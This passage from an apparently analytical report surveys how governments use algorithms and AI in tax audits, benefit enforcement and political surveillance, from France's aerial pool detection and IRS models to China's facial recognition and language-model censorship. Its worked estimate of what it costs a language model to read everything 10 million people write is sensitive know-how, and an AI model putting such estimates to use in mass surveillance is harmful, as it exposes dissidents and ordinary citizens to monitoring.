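The same tax administration got a very different result when it used an algorithm to choose firms for audits. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a risk score chose the other half. The score's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' audits and detected 47 percent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

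The 47 percent figure comes from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version, from Bachas and colleagues, gave 89 percent, and preliminary results in 2022 showed no clear difference in the sums detected. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reviewed *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* and reproduced every result in the main part of the paper, so a simple calculation error is unlikely. But because the estimate has changed so much, it is stronger evidence that inspectors did better than it is of the size of the improvement.

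The score described in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) compared each firm's tax returns with customs records, government payments and reports from other firms. It gave points for discrepancies and for anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. The researchers chose the weights by judgment rather than with machine learning, because they wanted a method that inspectors could understand and had too few digital records of past audits to train a program well.

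Inspectors knew which cases they had not chosen, and they were given no new pay or career incentives to work on them. They were reluctant to start these cases even when the firms were as large as the ones they had picked. The score may therefore have looked worse partly because inspectors put less effort into the cases it selected, but inspectors probably also knew things about local firms that were not in any database.

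Knebelmann and colleagues point out two reasons for the opposite results in Senegal's two experiments. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, unlike the temporary workers who valued houses. The valuation formula could also be trained on thousands of professional valuations, whereas nobody knew how much tax most firms were evading. An audit reveals evasion only at the firms chosen for audit, and only if the auditor finds it.

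Officials also had more control over audits than over house valuations. A computer could value a house even if the official disagreed with the method, but an audit didn't happen until an inspector started it. Houses are also hard to disguise, while firms that evade tax try to make their records look normal.

In the preliminary results, the score was more likely than inspectors to find evasion at firms with third-party data, and less likely at other firms. Such data existed for only about 28 percent of taxpayers. According to estimates in the later paper, even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that missing data was a bigger problem than the method of analysis.

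Italy's tax office has much fuller data on self-employed taxpayers. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained a program on these taxpayers' returns and past audits. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10 percent of audits with ones chosen by the program would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. Because the estimate was calculated from past audits, it could not show whether inspectors would have carried out the program's audits as willingly as those they chose themselves.

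According to IGC, an economic research centre, machine learning accurately identified "ghost firms" (companies that exist only on paper) in one Indian state, but this did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The program had learned from signs of fraud that did not always match what the law allowed officials to punish.

### Ghost buildings and Italian mayors

None of these experiments was large enough to test whether voters would punish a government for finding out more about them. An Italian programme that began in 2007 comes closer to such a test. The national land agency laid aerial photographs over its digital maps and found more than two million parcels of land with buildings missing from the register. The owners then had to register these "ghost buildings", and local governments collected more property tax.

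In *Ghost-House Busters* (2016), Lorenzo Casaburi and Ugo Troiano studied how the programme affected mayors' chances of re-election. This was a natural experiment, without random assignment. They compared changes in towns that had many ghost buildings with changes in towns that had few. Re-election rates were 4.8 percent higher in towns where the programme was one standard deviation more intensive. The effect was larger where people were less tolerant of tax evasion and where local government provided services more efficiently.

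The photographs helped with both collecting information and linking it, because officials could match a building they had never visited to a parcel with a known owner. They also exposed some people much more than others. Most voters had nothing to fear because they had already registered their houses, and they stood to gain if their neighbours started paying tax. So people may well consent to the state seeing more when it mainly reveals other people's evasion.

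The French landowners who took over land valuation in 1821 had the opposite incentive, and few of the people who would have gained from an accurate survey could vote. The comparison suggests that how much a government can learn depends partly on whose consent it needs, since a wide electorate may support a survey that a small group of property owners would block.

The Italian voters may have been rewarding their mayors for the roads or schools that the extra revenue paid for, rather than for the photographs themselves. That would fit the larger effect in well-run towns. A building is also much less private than a bank account or a conversation, so voters who welcome aerial photographs of houses might still object to a program that reads their messages.

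### From a tax trial to a limit on rulers

These experiments are the best evidence that hidden wealth limits what states collect, because they separate the effect of information from the effects of wealth, war and political change. They also show that the obstacle differs from place to place. Danish officials could verify wages but not self-employed income, while Liberian officials could identify an owner and still have no practical way to make him pay. Easier access to information would help the Danish officials, but the Liberian officials would also need courts and staff.

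A small trial can hold the rest of the state fixed, but its size also hides how people would react to a larger change. The few hundred property owners in Monrovia could not organise a revolt or rewrite the tax code. If Senegal used the simpler formula everywhere, the tax rate on its most expensive properties would almost quadruple, from 1.7 to 6.6 percent, and their owners probably include politically influential people. In surveys, taxpayers did not object to the formula, and they liked it slightly more after hearing that it was fairer. But they were responding to hypothetical bills, and the French landowners objected after receiving real ones.

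Some trials also left out the people with the most bargaining power. Liberia's tax authority excluded hotels, banks and other valuable properties from the first experiment because it did not want to risk the revenue. It excluded the owners with the largest debts from the second because it was already pursuing them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much a state can collect from people rich enough to bargain with it.

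Threats may also work less well on a larger scale. An office can follow up 50 cases more easily than 50,000, and owners will find out from one another whether anything happened to those who ignored the letter. Taxpayers with several years to adapt may move their evasion to something the office cannot see, as the Ecuadorian firms did with their costs.

The experiments are even less informative about hidden opposition, because no secret police force has published an experiment on its use of informers. Governments that let economists randomise tax notices and publish the results even when the notices fail are also unlikely to be typical.

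Most of the studies also did not measure whether anyone became harder to remove from office. Casaburi and Troiano did, and found that better-informed mayors were more likely to be re-elected. But those mayors could have lost their elections, so their power was far from entrenched.

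## Tax and benefit agencies that already use machine learning

Some governments now use machine learning on whole countries instead of trial samples. Without a comparison group, it is harder to tell how much the programs achieve, but official auditors in France and the United States have published figures on what the programs found, how often they were wrong, and what officials did next.

### Looking for swimming pools from the air

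In France a built-in swimming pool raises the tax on a property, and many owners do not declare theirs. Since 2021 the tax authority has searched for them with a system called Foncier innovant ("innovative property"). A 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes how it works. Aircraft photograph the whole country every three years, at a resolution of 25 centimetres. A program traces the outlines of pools and buildings and compares them with what owners have declared. Where the two differ, an official looks at the picture. If the pool seems real and untaxed, the authority asks the owner to declare it and then sends a bill, which can include several years of back tax.

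More than 60 percent of the program's detections are false alarms. It misclassifies farm tarpaulins and solar panels as pools, or assigns a pool to a neighbour whose house is closer to it. The authority chose to accept this rate because a stricter setting would have missed more real pools. At this stage, a false alarm takes up some of an official's time but none of the owner's time or money.

Officials also cannot tell from a photograph whether a pool is taxable. That depends on whether the owner could move the pool without demolishing it, so officials often have to discuss it with the owner.

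The pilot, in nine of France's departments, found over 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in about €10 million. By June 2023 the authority had contacted more than 120,000 owners across mainland France, and it expected to raise about €40 million from them, or roughly €330 each. The whole project costs about €35 million, so it has probably paid for itself. But the authority had originally hoped for €130 million, a target that France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, called unrealistic, according to its report *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025). The authority has since extended the search to garden sheds and verandas, according to 24matins' *Impôts 2026, l'IA du fisc élargit sa chasse aux abris de jardin* (2026).

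### Compared with Napoleon's surveyors

Foncier innovant went from starting its pilot to sending letters in every part of mainland France in less than two years, whereas Napoleon's cadastre took almost forty. A second phase, to find all undeclared buildings and update the cadastral map, began in a third of the departments in 2024 and was due to reach the last third in 2026.

The labour involved is also small. If 60 percent of detections are false, officials had to check about 300,000 of them to find 120,000 owners. If each check took five minutes, that is 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 16 people. Discussions with owners would add to that.

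Napoleon's surveyors had to create the map and the register, whereas the new program starts from existing ones and looks only for what is missing. In a country with no cadastre, the same photographs would show the buildings but not the owners' names, which Liberia's tax authority had to collect door to door. Machine learning therefore makes a register much cheaper to update than to create. Cheaper updating is still a big change for France, whose first cadastral maps were out of date for decades.

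France employed the equivalent of 1,156 full-time cadastral surveyors in 2015 and 816 in 2025. Much of this decline came before the new system, but unions expect the system to leave the remaining surveyors checking its work. They also complain that its outlines are less precise.

The same tax authority made far more expensive mistakes with an ordinary online form. In 2023 it asked owners to state who occupied each of 71 million homes and other premises. Many owners did not understand the difference between a second home and a vacant one, and owners left nearly a quarter of the premises undeclared. The authority had to cancel €1.07 billion of second-home tax for that year, compared with €377 million for the year before. It also cancelled two-thirds of what it had billed for 2024 under one of the taxes on vacant homes, mainly because owners do not owe this tax if they have tried and failed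 to sell or let the property at the market price, which an aerial photograph cannot show.

### Choosing whom to audit in France

Another French system selects tax returns for auditors to examine. A national office of about 30 people compares returns with other records the authority holds and with statistical estimates. When someone sells a flat, for example, a model estimates its value from details such as location, floor area and number of rooms, and the office flags the sale if the declared price is much lower. Every three months the office sends lists of anomalies to local auditors, who decide which ones to pursue. The government calls all this artificial intelligence, although some of the checks only test whether two figures agree.

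In 2018 these lists produced 14 percent of business audits. By 2025 they produced 57 percent of business audits and 63 percent of audits of individuals, according to a July 2026 report by the Assemblée nationale.

The Cour des comptes found that 65 percent of the income tax cases on the lists in 2023 led to a higher bill. For one tax break on rental property, 93 percent did. The lists were less reliable for inheritances, because the program lacked information that notaries had. For example, it might flag a missing declaration when the couple's marriage contract had left everything to the surviving spouse, who owed nothing. The authority had not evaluated the lists for each business tax, even though it relied on them most for businesses.

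The lists have been less successful at raising money. In 2023 they accounted for 44 percent of audits but only 13.8 percent of the resulting tax and penalties. The average audit from a list brought in €3,473, compared with €16,676 for one that local officials chose. Mathilde Feld, who wrote the 2026 parliamentary report, treats this as evidence that officials choose better than the program, and wants to cap the program's share of audits at 50 percent.

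The comparison is a little unfair to the program. Its figures leave out cases that an official had already opened, including some of the most valuable. The directorate that audits the largest companies does not use the lists. Most of the program's cases are also simple enough for officials to handle from a desk. If they take less than about a fifth as long as the others, they bring in more money per hour. Nobody knows whether they do, because the authority does not record how long each audit takes.

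By 2025 data mining accounted for €2.8 billion of the €17.1 billion billed through audits, according to the Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics' *Bilan du contrôle fiscal* (2026). The tax authority collected €11.4 billion from audits that year, some of it from earlier bills.

A hit rate also doesn't measure the evasion a program misses. To estimate that, a tax authority has to audit some people at random. France tried this in 2022 with 539 firms and found errors in 23.7 percent of them, compared with 33.6 percent in targeted audits. The sums were much smaller (€17,592 per random audit, against €131,700 per targeted one), so the authority decided not to repeat the random audits. This probably makes sense for one year's revenue, but it leaves the authority without a good way to discover kinds of evasion it isn't already looking for.

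### Auditing American partnerships

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO). *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector for the IRS (TIGTA), describes several of them.

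One IRS model checks nearly all individual tax returns. It learns how the lines of a return usually relate to one another, without examples of honest and dishonest returns. It then flags returns that don't fit those patterns, along with the three issues most worth examining in each. An examiner and a manager can add or drop issues. The model let the IRS move 14 people from sorting returns to auditing them, which the agency estimates could raise an extra $26.1 million a year. In tests, a companion model that chooses which returns to audit would have brought in more money per hour but also led to more audits that changed nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to use it.

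An unusual return can still be honest, so a model that flags unusual returns should be judged by its results. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had no adequate way to tell whether its models did better than the methods they replaced.

The most ambitious model covers large partnerships, which pass their profits on to their partners instead of paying income tax. Some have hundreds of thousands of partners, many of which are also partnerships, so it can be very hard to find out who ends up with the money. Tax specialists told the developers which transactions to treat as risky, and the model scored the returns for 2021.

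| Stage | Partnerships |
|---|---|
| Returns the model analysed | 282,884 |
| Returns it flagged | 1,617 |
| Returns that staff reviewed closely | 150 |
| Audits, including a few linked partnerships | 82 |
| Audits finished by December 2025 | 36 |
| Finished audits that changed the return | About 3 |

The first two numbers come from Taxpayers for Common Sense and CFO Brew (2026), and the last from the Journal of Accountancy, which reports that 92 percent of the finished audits changed nothing. Of all partnership audits of 2021 returns, 47 percent changed nothing. The early results are discouraging, but audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner, so the 43 still under way may well lead to changes more often. An audit that changes nothing also does not prove that the partnership owed nothing, since the auditors may have failed to trace the money.

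The shortage of auditors matters more than the model's accuracy. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that the IRS's audit rate for large partnerships fell from 2.7 percent for 2011 to under 0.1 percent for 2023, while the number of these partnerships more than doubled. In 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 of them whose balance sheets did not add up, a problem that can be found by simple subtraction. It got no reply from 163 and rejected the explanations of another 182. It then audited none of them, because it was short of staff and the legal deadline was too close.

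Congress gave the IRS $79.4 billion in 2022, partly to audit such partnerships, but later withdrew about two-thirds of it. The unit responsible for these partnerships lost over 20 percent of its staff in 2025. The IRS now plans to use more AI and fewer auditors, according to Money (2026), but GAO found that the staff cuts had also left the agency with too few people to build and support AI tools.

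### Reading documents and matching names

These programs work mostly with numbers and pictures. Language models can also read the contracts, invoices and letters that an auditor would otherwise have to open one at a time. Suppose a company deducts the cost of "landscaping and water feature, villa Les Pins". A language model could recognise that this may be a swimming pool at a director's holiday home and flag the invoice for an auditor, whereas a search for the word "pool" would miss it.

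Language models could also help match records when files share no common identifier. A land register might list "Martin Frères, 12 r. de la Gare" and a company register "SARL Martin Freres, 12 rue de la Gare". According to another report by the Assemblée nationale, France's audit-targeting project already uses fuzzy matching, which links names that are similar but not identical, along with databases of connections and text extraction from scanned documents. A language model can also take the rest of each document into account. But even if a program links only one person in a thousand to the wrong property, a register of 10 million people will contain 10,000 wrong links, any of which could lead to a false accusation.

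All the revenue figures above come from methods older than language models. The French tax authority has a language model called LLaMandement, but uses it to process amendments to bills, not to find evasion. In 5 to 10 percent of cases, its auditors leave out the code for why they corrected a return, which makes it harder to learn which of the program's flags were right. A language model could probably suggest the missing codes from the auditors' notes.

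Governments can avoid some of this reading by making firms report in a form that simple software can process. France scheduled electronic invoicing to become compulsory for larger firms in September 2026 and for smaller ones a year later. China's tax administration already collects invoice data through its Golden Tax system. The Cour des comptes notes that after Estonia introduced electronic invoicing in 2014, the share of unpaid VAT fell from 17 percent to 5 percent in four years, although other changes may have contributed.

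Pooled records also attract thieves. According to the French Senate, someone hacked Ficoba, the national register of bank accounts, in February 2026.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The two best-known failures of automated government both hurt people who received benefits. Australia's used no machine learning.

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government looked for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year, so a computer program divided them by 26. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half, the program assigned an income of A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when the person had correctly reported nothing, and calculated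 a debt. The person then had to disprove it, often with payslips from years earlier.

Officials had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Robodebt skipped much of that investigation, which let the government pursue far more people. The government claimed over A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before conceding in court in 2019 that a debt based only on averaged income was unlawful. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

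The tax office's information was mostly accurate because it came from employers. The government misinterpreted the figures, then demanded money without verifying the results. Better data would have helped, as would phoning the employer to check.

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, began using machine learning in 2013. Its model learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see from the model why a score was high.

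The model was only part of the problem. The authority read the law so strictly that a parent who made a small mistake, such as failing to prove part of a payment, could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. Officials also suspected whole groups without using the model. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

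Foncier innovant has a higher error rate than many people would tolerate in a benefits system, but it has done much less damage than the Dutch and Australian systems did. French officials discard the false alarms they find before sending any letters, and an owner they contact by mistake can explain the error, for example that the pool is inflatable. Dutch parents and Australian claimants had to prove their innocence to an agency that was already demanding money.

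Benefit agencies need much less enforcement capacity than tax auditors. They can stop paying or deduct a debt from the next payment, and few claimants can afford a lawyer, whereas a large partnership can keep auditors busy for years. A French member of parliament complained, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, that benefit agencies' algorithms were biased while the ultra-rich received too little scrutiny. This imbalance can arise even without biased algorithms. If machine learning produces equally good leads on claimants and partnerships, an agency that is short of staff will find the claimants easier to pursue.

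### Wealth that stays hidden

Cash is still hard to tax, mainly because agencies lack information about it. A builder who takes cash and spends it on groceries leaves very little for a program to find. French auditors rely on tip-offs and lucky clues. The Cour des comptes gives the example of a taxpayer who pays off a tax debt in cash after officials have tried to seize money from his bank accounts and found them empty. A program could compare a restaurant's declared sales with its purchases of flour and wine, but only if the suppliers record their sales honestly. Payments will become easier to trace mainly as people stop using cash.

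Wealth abroad is harder to classify. France can exchange tax information with more than 160 countries and sent them 7,145 requests in 2025, according to the Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics. But a foreign bank may know only that an account belongs to a company, and that company may belong to another company. Record linkage can trace the owners only as far as somebody has recorded them. A report presented at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale called for governments to share data on companies' real owners automatically, which they could do with existing technology. In March 2025, by contrast, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a law that would have made them report their owners to the government.

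Tax authorities often have a rough idea of who owes unpaid tax but do not pursue it. The IRS, for example, had a list of 345 large partnerships that had not explained their accounts. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration cites a study in which every dollar spent on auditing complex partnerships brought in $20, so cuts to the IRS are unlikely to have saved the government money overall. Congress may not have been trying to protect these partnerships in particular, since many of its members wanted a smaller IRS in general.

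France has a milder version of the same problem. The directorate that audits its largest companies had about 15 percent of its 292 auditor posts vacant, although each auditor brought in an average of €12 million in 2024. New recruits would probably bring in less, but still many times their salaries. French officials identified 44 percent less deliberate fraud in on-site audits in 2024 than in 2015. Feld blames staff cuts and the shift towards easy cases. The tax authority points out that data mining cannot prove fraud, because it can find a wrong figure without showing whether the taxpayer meant to deceive anyone.

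People with political protection have the least to fear from better data, because the state may already have records of their wealth. The Qing court knew roughly what the gentry were making from the rice tax and left them alone. A ruler who can see an ally's hidden wealth may have good reasons not to tax it, but could still threaten to tax it if the ally became disloyal.

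## Observed uses of AI to watch political opposition

Tax agencies start from records that employers and banks already keep, but police looking for a government's opponents have to start from what people say, write and do. Until recently, somebody had to listen, read and follow. This could require a great many people, as it did for East Germany's secret police, the Stasi.

### The Stasi's payroll

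In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16.4 million. It also had around 189,000 informers, according to a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs described in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). That is one staff member for every 180 residents and one informer for every 87. At the same ratios, a country of 10 million would need about 55,000 staff and 115,000 informers. At $30,000 per staff member, staff pay alone would be about $1.7 billion a year.

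All these people were still in place when the government fell. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past armed security forces, who did not fire. The Stasi had files on the leading dissidents, but by then the government lacked officials willing to order a massacre.

### Reading ten million people's messages

A language model can now do the reading. The cost of having one read everything that 10 million people write in a day depends on a few assumptions:

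- Each person writes 1,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, which is probably generous. That makes 10 billion words.
- Companies charge for language models by the token, a word or part of a word. English averages about 1.3 tokens per word, so the messages come to 13 billion tokens. Instructions to the model bring this to 15 billion.
- The model writes a 20-token verdict on each person, or 200 million tokens in all.
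- A small model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did in 2025. A large one costs $5 and $25, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did at the end of that year.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the messages | $1,500 | $75,000 |
| Writing the verdicts | $80 | $5,000 |
| Total per day | $1,580 | $80,000 |
| Total per year | $580,000 | $29 million |
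| Cost per person per year | 6 cents | $2.92 |

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break gets through 120,000 words. Reading all the messages would therefore take about 83,000 people every day, more than the Stasi's entire staff scaled to a country this size. At $30,000 each, they would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 85 times as much as the large model and over 4,000 times as much as the small one. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling, so the 2025 prices are more likely too high than too low. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the small model would cost less than $6 million a year.

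The calculation leaves out the cost of getting the messages. A government has to make companies hand them over, break into phones, or ban the apps whose encryption it cannot get around. The calculation also leaves out spoken conversations, which Stasi informers could hear but a program can hear only through a nearby microphone. But once a government has the text, a shortage of people to read it hardly limits surveillance.

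### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Easier surveillance does not necessarily reduce protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful test, and it covers facial recognition in China. The study drew on a database of events in news reports for 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

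The first finding is that Chinese authorities bought the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

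A local boom or crisis could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. Thunder, rain and poor visibility affect whether people gather outdoors, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are protesting. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of weather that best predicted unrest. Security agencies also bought more facial recognition after unrest that the weather had helped cause, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

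It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the prefectures with the most unrest bought the most software. The study therefore compares the effect of good protest weather in places where police had more or less of it. Good weather increased unrest by about a quarter less where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition software. For example, weather that would normally lead to eight extra incidents would lead to six. The weather's effect fell by at least half where police had bought both more software and more cameras, but cameras alone made no difference.

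Facial recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals had no detectable effect on unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or well-run local government. But software purchases were not random, as the weather was, and prefectures that bought a lot of software may also have recruited more informers or tightened control in other ways that the study could not measure. The simplest version of the estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, although the versions that adjust for population meet it.

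The software also reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, which does not mean it prevented a quarter of all protests. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

### What the firms gained

Rulers have usually had to pay for information out of the revenue they could collect. In China, some surveillance spending also helped build an industry. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting.

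These firms gained more than firms whose first contracts came from non-security agencies in similarly restless places. Firms that won no contracts did not seem to suffer. The most likely explanation is that police contracts bring in money and give firms access to huge collections of faces and video, which they can use to train products they can sell to any customer.

This creates a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, the purchases improve the software, and better software helps the police with the next round of unrest. The cycle could weaken over time if firms learn less from later contracts than from their first. The study measured only the effect of the first contract.

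### What researchers have measured since 2020

The study's data end before language models became widely available, and newer work is less conclusive about causes. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, also separates cameras from the software that identifies people. It located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on how many protests a city had. Protests were rarer within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, and some may have moved a few streets away.

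Both studies suggest that recognising people matters more than recording them. Without recognition software, somebody has to watch the video, and there are still too few people to do that.

Police also need someone to act on what the software finds. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each watch a set of households and try to settle disputes before they grow. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who used 51,611 government contracts to study how cities monitor these workers. The workers must carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that introduced this kind of monitoring had fewer protests.

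This is some of the first evidence that digital surveillance can make rulers less dependent on intermediaries for political policing. Live photographs would have made it harder for the neighbourhood staff in Meritown to reuse old pictures of volunteers. But a phone can only show that a grid worker visited a building, not that his report on its residents is honest. Han Zhang also argues that information alone does not prevent protest.

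Surveillance may also lose some of its effect as people get used to it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, compared national survey answers from around the time of two Chinese pilot projects. They found that surveillance made people more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect faded as people learned the real risk of breaking them. People might not relax in the same way about protesting, which carries much heavier penalties.

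Censorship makes all of this harder to measure. The American organisation Freedom House counts protests in China using news, social media and civil society groups. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 between April and June, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of this decline to a censorship campaign. In February the internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide posts that "incite negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on the video app Douyin then fell by half. Even before the campaign, two-thirds of the 2,970 Douyin posts about protest that Freedom House checked had disappeared.

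A study that counts reported protests can therefore mistake the effect of censorship for the effect of policing. Beraja and colleagues argued that this was unlikely to explain their results, because censors at the time mostly allowed news of local unrest, and because the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. A repeat of the study with data from 2026 could not rely on the first argument.

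### Language models in censorship, policing and courts

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives the fullest account of how Chinese authorities use language models. It relies largely on procurement documents, job advertisements, and statements by companies and officials about their own systems. These sources are good evidence of which systems agencies are buying and what they want them to do, but weaker evidence of how well the systems work.

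AI now does much of the routine censorship in China. Chinese law makes companies censor their own platforms, and the biggest sell their tools to smaller firms. Baidu, for example, offers a system that sorts posts and sends the doubtful ones to human reviewers, whose decisions help train the model. A Tencent system also assigns risk scores to users and can check workplace group chats.

People still make the difficult censorship decisions. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for censorship jobs, in which employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen". Models have trouble with satire, coded language, and a party line that keeps changing. Better models will probably handle satire, but changes in the party line are harder because no model can learn a new rule until somebody in the party has decided on it.

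Few censors can read Uyghur, Tibetan or Mongolian, and commercial language models handle these languages badly because there is little money in improving them. The Chinese government is funding models that can read them, and its stated purpose is to monitor what people write and say in these languages. The shortage of censors who can read them has given speakers some protection, which these models could remove.

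The police are at an earlier stage of using language models. In February 2025, police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, announced that a system using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Many cities have "city brains", which combine data from cameras and other sensors to manage traffic and public order, but Ryan and colleagues found that these had only begun to use language models.

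In court, a model can change how officials behave even when a person makes the final decision. Prosecutors in Shanghai have a system that recommends whether to charge someone and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than it recommends has to explain why and send a form to a superior, while agreeing with it takes no extra work. Anhui province claims that its system, which handles offences such as theft and dangerous driving, has cut the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 percent.

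China's courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so judges protected few defendants even before these systems arrived. The time these systems save could still matter to a ruler, because finding more suspects is of limited use if prosecutors cannot keep up.

### Selling the systems abroad

Governments can import this technology instead of developing it themselves. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Other countries were the sellers in most of the deals.

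Among the 100 largest economies, established democracies bought more of these systems than other countries, averaging about 18 deals each compared with 8.5. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more than one would expect from their purchases of other advanced technology. They were also more likely to buy from China, especially in years of unrest. American exports showed no such political pattern.

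Political institutions also tended to get worse in the countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest. The systems may not have caused this, since a leader trying to consolidate power would probably buy cameras and weaken the courts at about the same time. The study also counts deals without weighting them by size, and it relies mostly on company announcements.

More recent figures suggest the market is still large. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study which found that 11 African governments had spent over $2 billion on AI surveillance, of which Nigeria spent more than $470 million. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) stresses that the international market for these systems extends well beyond authoritarian governments.

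### Bought and pooled data in the United States

In a democracy, courts and legislatures have more say over which data officials may use. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But phone apps also record locations, and data brokers sell those records. Several federal agencies have bought such data without a warrant, arguing that the ruling does not apply to data for sale.

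In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned that officials could use purchased data to identify everyone who attended a protest. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

US federal agencies have also begun to pool their records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered them to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. The next month the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people it was looking for. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS found matches for about 47,000, or less than 4 percent. In November a federal judge blocked the arrangement after finding that it had probably broken the law that keeps tax records confidential.

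That data-sharing targeted immigrants, not political opponents, but the government has also targeted political speech. In 2025 the State Department reportedly used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas so that it could revoke their visas. That September a federal judge ruled that the government's policy of detaining and deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

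In both cases, a court acted only after officials had started using the information. That is still much more protection than a Chinese protester has, but a judge who stops an agency from using a file does not necessarily make it delete every copy.

AI companies can also refuse to help. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for all lawful purposes unless the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI made an agreement with the department and later added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. These restrictions matter because much of what people would call mass surveillance is lawful. For example, an agency that is allowed to buy millions of location histories is also allowed to analyse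 them with a language model.

If a company refuses to supply a government, the government can still download a capable open model and run it without the developer knowing. It can also use a company's model secretly. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation misusing Claude. A company has to monitor its own customers to catch such users.

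### A hundred thousand wrong names

In the earlier example of an invented city, a program that classified 99 percent of people correctly still flagged far more harmless residents than organisers. If a government used such a program to look for 1,000 organisers among 10 million people, its list would contain 990 organisers and 99,990 other people.

Investigators then have to sort the list. At ten hours per person, the job takes about a million hours, or a year's work for roughly 600 people, which a country of this size can afford. But if the program scores everyone again each month and makes new mistakes every time, the government needs about 7,000 investigators.

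AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, could do much of this more cheaply. One person writes about 475,000 tokens a year, which the large model could read for $2.40. Even if an agent used twenty times as many tokens, because it reread the messages and looked up payments and journeys, the whole list would cost about $5 million.

Cheap sorting is not necessarily accurate. An agent that uses the same evidence as the first program may make the same errors, and it has no reliable way to learn from them. If the police arrest a man before he has organised anything, nobody finds out whether he would have. If a court then convicts him, as Chinese courts nearly always do, the program will appear correct in the records even if it was wrong.

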